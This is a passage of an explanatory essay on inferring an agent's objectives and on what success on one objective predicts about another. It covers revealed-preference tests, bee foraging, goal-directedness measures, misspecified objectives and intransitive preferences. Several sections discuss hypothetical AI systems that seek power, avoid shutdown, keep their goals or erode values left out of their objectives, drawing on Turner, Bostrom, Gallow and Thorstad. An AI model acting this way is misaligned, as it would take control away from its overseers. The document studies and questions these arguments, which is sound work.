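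*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) sets out the theorem behind the test, which goes back to the economist Sydney Afriat. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous utility function, always higher for more goods, that every purchase maximises within its budget.

Real shoppers often break GARP, so economists want to know by how much. Afriat's efficiency index, proposed in 1973, ignores comparisons with baskets the shopper could only just afford. At efficiency level e, a basket counts as passed over only if it would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e below which no loops remain. For the shopper above, the week 1 comparison holds until e drops below 0.5, because the apples cost half of what she spent. The week 2 comparison holds until e drops below 0.8.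 The loop needs both comparisons, so it disappears once e drops below 0.8, and her index is 0.8. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality. Many economists say that a shopper with a score of 0.8 wastes 20% of her income. Echenique objects that it is unclear what she could have bought more cheaply. If they mean the same two baskets, she could have saved 35%, not 20%, by buying each one in the week when it was cheaper and spending $13 instead of $20. If they mean the same utility, no utility function fits her choices.

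Polisson and Quah give a more careful interpretation of a shopper's score of 0.8. Whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to her, she could have reached the same utility for almost 20% less in at least one week. For some such function, she could not have saved appreciably more than that in any week. The score does not measure how often she went wrong. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each switch between spending a tenth of the budget on one good and spending nine tenths on it. Alice switches once in ten weeks and Bob switches every week, yet both score 0.8.

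The test avoids the emptiness problem because the economist decides in advance that an outcome is a basket of goods. If the economist counted buns in week 1 and buns in week 2 as different goods, the loop would disappear, as it did for Maurice. Passing the test does not identify the shopper's utility function, since many functions will usually fit, and the test can't detect a shopper whose mistakes are consistent. Economists can narrow the candidates by calculating the index for a smaller family of functions, such as those that fit expected utility theory.

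### Why honeybees fly home with room to spare

When biologists have a few specific objectives in mind, they can work out what an animal would do under each and compare the predictions with its behaviour. Honeybees often return to the hive before their crop, the organ in which they carry nectar, is full. They do this even at feeders that never run dry. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, tested two explanations. If G is the energy in the nectar a bee collects, C the energy she spends on the trip and T the time it takes, she might maximise either of these:

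- net rate of gain: (G − C)/T
- energy efficiency: (G − C)/C

Like the courier, who can save time or fuel, a bee collecting nectar can save time or energy. Flying takes about 1% more energy for each extra milligram she carries, so every flower she visits increases the energy she needs for later flights. But each trip also takes a fixed amount of time and energy, because she has to fly out and back and spend about four minutes in the hive. Visiting more flowers spreads that time and energy over more nectar. A bee that is saving energy should turn back fairly early, when the extra energy needed to carry the load outweighs this benefit. A bee that is saving time should stay longer, since returning early means spending another four minutes in the hive for a small load.

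The experimenters trained 12 marked bees to visit a feeder 30 metres from the hive. The feeder had three artificial flowers, each with one microlitre of sugar solution, and the experimenters refilled a flower after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long the bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower. The average flight time ranged from about 4 seconds for one bee to about 50 seconds for another. Each bee made eight trips, and the analysis used the last four.

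A bee's full crop holds the nectar from about 55 flower visits. When the flowers were close together, a bee maximising her net rate and a bee maximising efficiency should both have collected nearly full crops, so those trips could not show which objective a bee was pursuing. With 20 seconds between flowers, the rate maximiser should make 55 visits and the efficiency maximiser 19.

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues calculated both predictions for each bee, using her own flight and handling times. The observed loads differed significantly from the net-rate predictions (t = 8.54, p < 0.001) but not from the efficiency predictions (t = 0.43). Efficiency still fitted better than net rate when the researchers doubled or halved their estimates of the bees' energy costs. The fit was not exact, however, as the bees made only about 0.66 of an extra visit for each additional flower that the efficiency model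 predicted.

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggest that a worker bee can fly only a limited amount before her flight metabolism wears out. If so, every calorie she spends in flight uses up part of her working life, and a hive with a limited number of workers will collect more if they save energy. Efficiency may then be a means to a larger objective, increasing the hive's total stores.

Later experiments complicate the result. *Effect of ambient temperature on crop loading in the honey bee* again found that efficiency explained crop loads better than net rate. But *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* found that bees carrying the same weight used more energy when the food source was richer, and concluded that the load does not determine how much energy foraging takes. If carrying more weight takes no extra energy, a bee pursuing either objective should have filled its crop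 in the 1985 experiment, and neither objective explains why the bees returned without full crops. The biologist Josué Núñez proposed instead that bees return early to exchange information with other workers.

*Honeybee economics* found that the objective may depend on conditions. Bees maximised their rate of intake when food was unlimited, but saved energy when food flowed too slowly for them to collect it faster. The 1985 experiment therefore gives strong evidence against net rate under the conditions it tested, and weaker evidence for efficiency. Such an experiment can only compare objectives that researchers have thought of, and its conclusions depend on the animal being good at pursuing one of them.

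### Measuring a mouse's pursuit of cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure from AI research that does not assume the agent is good at what it does. The observer states a utility function and hypothesizes that the agent is pursuing it with some level of skill. The measure scores how well this hypothesis predicts the agent's actions.

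Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For each level of success, the method predicts behaviour that is as random as possible while still achieving that level, which is where the phrase "maximum entropy" comes from. Here that gives:

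P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action)

The number β stands for the mouse's skill. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. The value that best predicts this mouse's behavior is β = log 2, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, that it goes to the cheese.

The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability of the mouse's actual move, minus the same average for random guessing. For this mouse, 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

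A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The formula allows β to be negative, so a policy that minimises the utility function scores as highly as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the agent's result is to be an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time is not doing so by chance. They note that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. Without that change, a high score shows that the mouse's movements are related to the cheese, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

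The score also depends on how hard the objective is to achieve. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target at the edge of a grid without being blown off a cliff. The best policy's score fell as the researchers widened the target from one square to four, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the target.

Every fixed policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, as in Shah's construction, so the observer has to restrict the utility function to other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. A low score may mean only that the observer left out the variable the agent cares about.

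In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze has no cheese, an observer can't tell a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. If there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be that piece, any piece or an end to its hunger. An experimenter could separate some of these goals by swapping the piece for another, but a goal can always be described more finely. These examples do show that a goal-directedness score is relative to the utility function and variables the observer chose. MacDermott and colleagues include this relativity in their definition and treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that those variables provide, so two observers who make the same choices will get the same score.

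Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure of goal-directedness that does not require a stated utility function. They compare drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it with drawing a policy at random. By their measure, a policy is goal-directed to the extent that the first method is more likely than the second to produce it. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some are near-optimal for many more than others. In their small simulated worlds, policies that stayed in one place tended to score low.

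### Telling a different goal from a lack of ability

An agent may also score poorly because it is bad at the task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate an agent's abilities, then compare its performance with the best it could achieve using them. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative score, unlike the mouse that runs from the cheese.

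If an agent's behaviour fits more than one objective, an observer may be able to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on her strong hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is above or below one half. This only works if we correctly understand what the parts of the program represent.

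*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The researchers asked the model to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. In some grids it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. These moves alone do not show whether the model had acquired a second goal or wrongly took the key to be useful.

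The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. They used these to recover a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the model's map. It would then be evidence of a poor map rather than a different goal, as with the driver who wanted to save fuel but misread the road.

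## What does success on one objective predict about another?

Suppose we know that a courier wants to save time and is very good at it. What this implies about her fuel use and noise depends on how the scores for time, fuel and noise are related across the routes she could take.

### Reshuffling the scores

The simplest case is one in which the scores have nothing to do with each other. Let u be the objective an agent pursues, and let u₁ to uₙ be the scores it gives to n options. To make another objective, v, write the n scores on cards, shuffle the cards and deal one to each option. The agent picks option k, the best by u. Every card is equally likely to land on option k, so the expected score of the agent's choice on v is:

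E[v(k)] = (1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is just the average score of all the options.

Suppose five options score 10, 6, 5, 3 and 1 by u, and v assigns the same five scores to them at random. An agent that picks the best option by u scores 10 on u, but its expected score on v is only 5. Any option picked without knowing v's scores has the same expected score on v, including the worst option by u. The agent's choice has a one in five chance of being the best by v and a one in five chance of being the worst, so its success on u is not evidence of either success or failure on v.

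If the v scores are in random order, an agent that can look at some of them before it chooses gains no advantage, on average, from a good method of deciding which to look at. Suppose three closed boxes hold $1, $2 and $3 in random order, and a player may open two and keep the larger prize. The box left closed is equally likely to hold any of the three prizes, so the player keeps $3, $3 or $2, an average of $8/3. No rule for choosing boxes improves on this, because whatever the first box holds, the other two prizes are equally likely to be in either order.

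*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a general version of this result. It covers methods that search a finite set of options without checking any option twice, including methods that use the scores found so far to choose the next option. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to options, every such method performs equally well after checking the same number of options. The same holds if the average covers only the rearrangements of a single ranking, as in the card example. A method that always moves towards higher scores therefore does no better, on average, than one that always moves towards lower ones. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on average across the rest.

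Real problems have structure. Neighbouring routes, for instance, take similar times, and a courier can use that. Wolpert and Macready accept this, and show that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. Decades of research on the travelling-salesman problem, for example, have produced methods that suit the kinds of tours researchers want to find. But structure helps only if someone knows what it is and chooses a method that exploits it. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready also conclude that doing better than random requires knowledge of the specific problem. Similarly, an observer who wants to predict performance on v from success on u needs to know something about how the two are related.

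### Correlated objectives

The most basic thing to know is the correlation between u and v across the options, which runs from −1 to 1. Reshuffled scores have a correlation of zero on average. Suppose instead that there are 100 independent options, that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and that we measure each score in standard deviations from its mean. If the correlation is ρ, we can write an option's score on v as:

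v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) × z

If an option's value on a second objective is v = ρu + z, where u is its value on the first objective and z is unrelated to u and averages zero, then an agent that picks the option with the highest u gets a high u, but its expected z is still zero. The expected v of its choice is therefore ρ times the expected u.

The highest of 100 such scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.3, the agent's choice has an expected score of 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 on v. That is better than about three quarters of the options, but far below the 2.5 that an agent pursuing v could expect. The choice will still be below average on v a little more than one time in five. If the correlation is −0.3, the expected score is −0.75.

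When the agent has more options to choose from, it does better on u, and the effect on v grows. With 1,000 options, the highest u is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of −0.3, the expected score on v falls from −0.75 to about −0.97.

These figures depend on the relationship being the same for good and bad options, and often it isn't. Long detours waste both time and fuel, so across all the routes in a city, faster ones tend to use less fuel. But a skilled courier ignores the detours and chooses between routes like A and B, where the faster one uses more fuel. An observer who measured the correlation across all routes would expect her to save fuel by taking the faster route, when she would use more.

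### Paying for one task out of two

Objectives often conflict because they draw on the same limited resource. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a building contractor is remodelling a house. The homeowner can see whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Should the contract include a bonus for finishing on time?

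In the model, the contractor will work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay and finds an hour of any task equally hard. Care isn't measured, but a job done without any is worth nothing. Under a flat fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's instructions. With a bonus for speed, each hour moved from care to speed raises the contractor's pay at no extra effort, so the contractor spends all the hours on speed.

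For example, suppose the contractor willingly works eight hours a day, and a day's work is worth the hours of care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Under a flat fee, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get work worth 16. Under any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends no time on care, so even a ten-hour day produces work worth 0. The best contract therefore has no bonus. This result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists had often explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay.

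The conclusion depends on the tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. If the tests are perfectly accurate and the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. C₁₂ measures how much the teacher's cost of further effort on one rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the cost of further effort on thinking skills rises as the teacher does more of it. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 14. Rising test scores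 are then a good sign for thinking skills too, but when the tasks compete, a bonus that raises scores draws effort away from thinking skills.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave as the model predicts. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure. This is evidence about which contracts firms choose, not about how much harm a bonus would have done. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

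### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine keeps increasing its score on an objective that omits some of what its owner values. In one example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100.

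Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest of all. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. Suppose it starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. As it improves its own score, it might pass through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' utility |
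|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system's success benefits the designers, because a little revenue and engagement are worth more than the diversity and well-being they replace. After the second row, every further gain in the system's score makes the designers worse off. Someone who tested the system only in its early stages would conclude that success on one objective means success on the other.

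The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions. The owner's utility must rise with every attribute, and raising any attribute must use up some of a limited resource that all the attributes share. The machine's objective must rise with each attribute it includes and leave out at least one. The machine's score must also eventually approach the highest it can achieve.

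The result depends mainly on two further conditions. The first is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the owner. This is typically true when each additional unit of an attribute benefits the owner less, relative to the resources it requires. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem states that for any level of utility, however low, there is a threshold such that if the omitted attribute can fall below it, the machine will eventually reduce the owner's utility to that level or lower.

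The proof starts with the set of possible states that give the owner at least the chosen level of utility. Because this set is compact, one of its states scores highest on the machine's objective. From that state, the machine can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it is scored on. The new state scores higher than any state in the set, so a machine that keeps approaching its highest possible score must eventually leave the set.

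Without compactness, the damage need not occur. Suppose the owner values the sum of two attributes, and the only limit is that this sum can't exceed 10. A machine that maximises one attribute can keep raising it forever while lowering the other by the same amount, and the owner's utility can stay at 10. The machine may also do little harm if the omitted attributes have high minimum values, even if it pushes them down to those minimums.

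Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two changes to how the machine works. In the first, the machine holds every omitted attribute fixed, so any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a gain for the owner. But the machine must then protect many things that nobody has listed for it. In the second, the owner keeps updating the objective. This offers no guarantee if the machine may waste resources, since the machine could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the owner's only safe move is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the owner can make steady gains by always including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should stop the system.

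### Means that serve many goals

Success on one objective can also produce resources that an agent can use for others. A firm that sets out only to make money can later spend it on cleaner vans, a hospital or a football team. Time and information can likewise serve many objectives. So success on one objective may predict some success on others even when the objectives have nothing in common.

The best-known version of this idea comes from debates about artificial intelligence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, from curing diseases to making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would still find many of the same means useful, and so would be likely to pursue them. The means Bostrom lists are survival,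 keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had reached similar conclusions in 2008.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this idea a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

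V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could obtain starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

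Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or enter a room with two final states and settle in whichever it prefers. If the values 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random to the three states, switching off has an expected value of 2 and entering the room has an expected value of 8/3, for the same reason that the player with three boxes could expect $8/3. The best state is in the room in four of the six possible assignments. Each state on its own still has an expected value of 2, as the reshuffling proof implies. The room has a higher expected value because the agent chooses between its two states after the values are assigned.

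Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a relabelled copy of everything another action leads to, and the agent can reach these futures only through those actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is because whenever the action with fewer options is better, swapping the values of its futures with those of their copies makes the other action better. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

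The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly in environments with a finite number of states. It also counts every rearrangement equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

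Gallow objects that Bostrom too quickly infers that something is rational to pursue from the fact that it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Whether an agent should seek a resource depends on what it would take to get, the chance of failure and what else the agent could do. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first.

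He then tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires can concern how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In a single decision between two acts, with no later choices to consider, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act, even if one of them would gain her resources or save her life.

Gallow finds three biases. First, when there are more than two acts, Sia is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. If her desires for different outcomes vary independently with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act certain to produce one outcome also has standard deviation σ. For an act equally likely to produce any of four outcomes, the standard deviation is σ/2, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. So the certain act is more likely to be the best available, and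 also more likely to be the worst. Second, in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Third, she tends to favour acts that allow her more choices later, which agrees with the theorem about keeping options open.

However, a bias towards more choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends a game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many more choices, she will usually prefer to play if her desires are chosen at random. Gallow also points out that an option can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion may favour round numbers, but hardly any particular number has a good chance of being picked.

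The bias towards keeping one's desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list, but it can also be disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has. This counts against treating every change of goal as a mistake, but it doesn't refute Gallow's calculation, which concerns how an agent with its present desires would rank the results of changing them.

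Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AI systems will seize power has to show that they would want power enough to accept the harm involved in seizing it, and this does not follow from the fact that power would be useful to them.

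Thorstad also questions what we can learn from counting rearrangements. In the example with three final states, suppose we replace the single "off" state with three harmless states that the agent can't leave, in each of which it only counts a different kind of sheep. The best of the five states is now a sheep-counting state in three out of five rearrangements, so most rearrangements favour going there. He calls a large version of this Dreamland. If the counting argument is sound, designers could make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument gives little reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. As with Maurice, the answer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

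The possibility of rearranging an agent's values also doesn't show that the agent could easily have had the rearranged ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but his actual values were not picked at random from the two sets. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict a particular agent's behaviour, though it is weaker when we know almost nothing about how the agent got its objective.

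An agent can also pursue the means to a goal without ever reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at a useful intermediate state or go on to its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 but is followed by 100 steps with no reward, so the agent averages about 10 per step. If the designer mistakenly adds a reward of 50 per step for being at the intermediate state, the agent will get the most reward by staying there forever. Its success at the intermediate objective is then no evidence that it will ever reach the goal.

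### Ability and aim

Resources and skill increase what an agent can achieve on many objectives, but they don't determine which objective it pursues. How much fuel a courier could save if she tried depends on her ability, but how much she will save also depends on her aim. The example with 100 options can separate ability from aim.

Suppose the agent has to estimate the true scores. Let its ability be the correlation between its estimates and the true scores on whichever objective it pursues, and assume its errors are unrelated to everything else. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, its expected score on that objective is 2.5 times its ability. The table gives its expected score on v, in standard deviations above or below the mean.

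| What the agent pursues | Ability 0.5 | Ability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| v itself | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| u, which has a correlation of 0.3 with v | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| u, which has no correlation with v | 0 | 0 |
| u, which has a correlation of −0.3 with v | −0.38 | −0.68 |

An agent of modest ability that pursues objective v does better on v than a very able agent that pursues objective u, even when the two objectives partly agree. Where they conflict, greater ability in the second agent leads to worse results on v. For example, teaching the city's roads to a courier who tries to save time may increase the employer's fuel costs, because the courier may find faster routes that use more fuel.

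The table also depends on the assumption that ability carries over from u to v, which has to be tested separately. Knowledge of the roads helps with both time and fuel, but skill at overtaking helps only with time. The firm could test whether the courier is able to save fuel by paying her to do so for a week and reading the gauge. To learn whether she will save fuel without being paid for it, the firm would have to see which route she takes when the quickest is not the most economical and the choice is hers.

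## Can an agent with several goals be rational about all of them together?

A courier who cares about both time and fuel needs a way to weigh them against each other before she can choose between a faster route and one that uses less fuel. Even if she ranks the routes consistently by each goal, her overall preferences may be inconsistent. The American mathematician Kenneth May showed this in 1954 with an experiment about marriage.

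### Marriage partners and majority rule

May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary partners, x, y and z, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students saw only two partners at a time and could not say they were indifferent. Moscati (2004) reports in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* that 17 of them (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices form a cycle, like Maurice's preferences about Rome and the mountains, so no utility function over the three partners can represent them.

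According to May, these students picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. The ranking on each criterion is transitive, but choosing by a majority of criteria produces a cycle. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet had described the same problem among voters.

Carelessness can't easily explain this result. If all 62 students had tossed coins, about 8 would have produced this cycle and about 8 the opposite one, but all 17 cycles ran in the direction that majority rule predicts. Still, the choices were imaginary, and a student who found two partners equally attractive had to pick one.

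### Do people repeat their cycles?

In a study published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to say which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13. He asked them again two months later. Moscati reports that the students produced 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, and that only three students produced none. But more than 90% of the first-round cycles did not reappear in the second, and Rose blamed these on careless answers. He thought the remaining cycles arose because students had chosen at random between crimes they judged about equally serious.

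The economist Andreas Papandreou tested a weaker condition that allows for some inconsistency. He had 18 students choose repeatedly between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert versus two of each. If a student usually chose x over y and usually chose y over z, the condition required her to choose x over z at least as often as she chose y over z. In at least 704 of 810 cases, the choices gave no reason to reject the condition.

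Random errors can produce cycles even in someone whose real preferences are transitive. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer to one question in five. If she compares three options in pairs, she will produce a cycle 16% of the time, but the same cycle on two occasions less than 2% of the time. A cycle that people repeat is therefore much better evidence of intransitive preferences than one that appears once.

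Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, applied this idea to gambles that Amos Tversky had used in a famous 1969 study. Three of them were:

- A: a 29% chance of $5.00
- C: a 38% chance of $4.50
- E: a 46% chance of $4.00

Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the higher chance of winning, unless the chances differ by less than 10 percentage points, in which case they choose the one with the larger prize. They will choose A over C and C over E, because the chances in each pair are close and the first gamble has the larger prize. But they will choose E over A, because E's chance of winning is 17 points higher.

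Tversky reported that some people did choose in this way, but his main experiment used only eight people, whom he had selected from 22 because their choices in an earlier test were the least transitive. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the gambles to hundreds of people, very few repeated a cycle. Cycles were slightly more common, though still rare, when the researchers showed the probabilities as pie charts without numbers.

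Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, tested 136 people on several sets of gambles, some of whom answered the same question up to 40 times. Only one person showed cycles in two sets that a single rule of this kind could explain. Many participants seem to have changed their preferences during the study, but there was little sign that their preferences were cyclic at any stage. The gambles were designed to detect people who ignore small differences, but not people who count criteria as May's students did, so majority rule might still produce stable cycles in choices like those the students made.

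### Weights, priorities and gaps

The simplest way to avoid cycles is to add the goals together with fixed weights. If a litre of fuel is worth w minutes to the courier, she can give each route a total cost:

cost = minutes + w × litres

Suppose a litre is worth w minutes to the courier. Route A takes 20 minutes and 5 litres, so it totals 20 + 5w minutes. Route B takes 30 minutes and 3 litres, so it totals 30 + 3w. A is better only if w is below 5. Because each route gets a single number, the courier can't prefer routes in a cycle. But she needs an exchange rate between minutes and litres, which she may not have.

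The courier doesn't need an exchange rate between time and fuel if she gives time strict priority. She compares times first and looks at fuel only to break ties. This also gives a consistent ranking, but she would have to burn any amount of fuel to save one second. And it violates the continuity axiom, because she would refuse even the tiniest chance of a longer trip in return for a large fuel saving.

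Ignoring small differences in time is a natural remedy, but it brings cycles back. Suppose she ignores differences of less than five minutes, and three routes take 20, 24 and 28 minutes and use 5, 4 and 3 litres of fuel. She prefers the 24-minute route to the 20-minute one, and the 28-minute route to the 24-minute one, because they save fuel. But she prefers the 20-minute route to the 28-minute one because it is eight minutes quicker.

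She could also leave some routes unranked, by preferring one route to another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. She would then prefer B to C, but have no preference between A and B. This violates the completeness axiom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remark that it is "very dubious" whether treating this axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient.

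Having no preference between two routes is different from being indifferent between them. If the courier were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A if it became ten seconds quicker. But if she has no view about how much fuel a minute is worth, making A ten seconds quicker won't help her decide. Philosophers call this kind of missing preference a preferential gap.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria instead of voters

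In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the rankings of several voters. It applies equally to one person who ranks options by several criteria. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, at least two, each of which may rank the options in any order. We want a rule that always turns these rankings into one complete and transitive ranking, and that meets three further conditions:

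- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion decides the overall ranking whenever it prefers one option to another.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this. The majority rule behind May's cycles does not give a transitive ranking, and leaving options unranked makes the ranking incomplete. Strict priority lets one criterion decide whenever it has a preference.

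A weighted sum drops the condition that only the rankings of the two options matter. A ranks first on time and B ranks first on fuel whether A is ten minutes quicker or two hours quicker. But if a litre is worth ten minutes to the courier, the weighted sum ranks B first when A saves ten minutes and A first when it saves two hours. Using amounts in this way is easier to accept for minutes and litres, which can be measured, than for intelligence and looks, since May's students knew only who had more of each. Arrow's theorem therefore allows an agent to be consistent about several goals, but the agent needs to know more than how each goal ranks the options.

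### Taking decisions one at a time

An agent can also go wrong by considering each decision on its own, which economists call narrow bracketing. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions at once:

- Decision 1: a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Decision 2: a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

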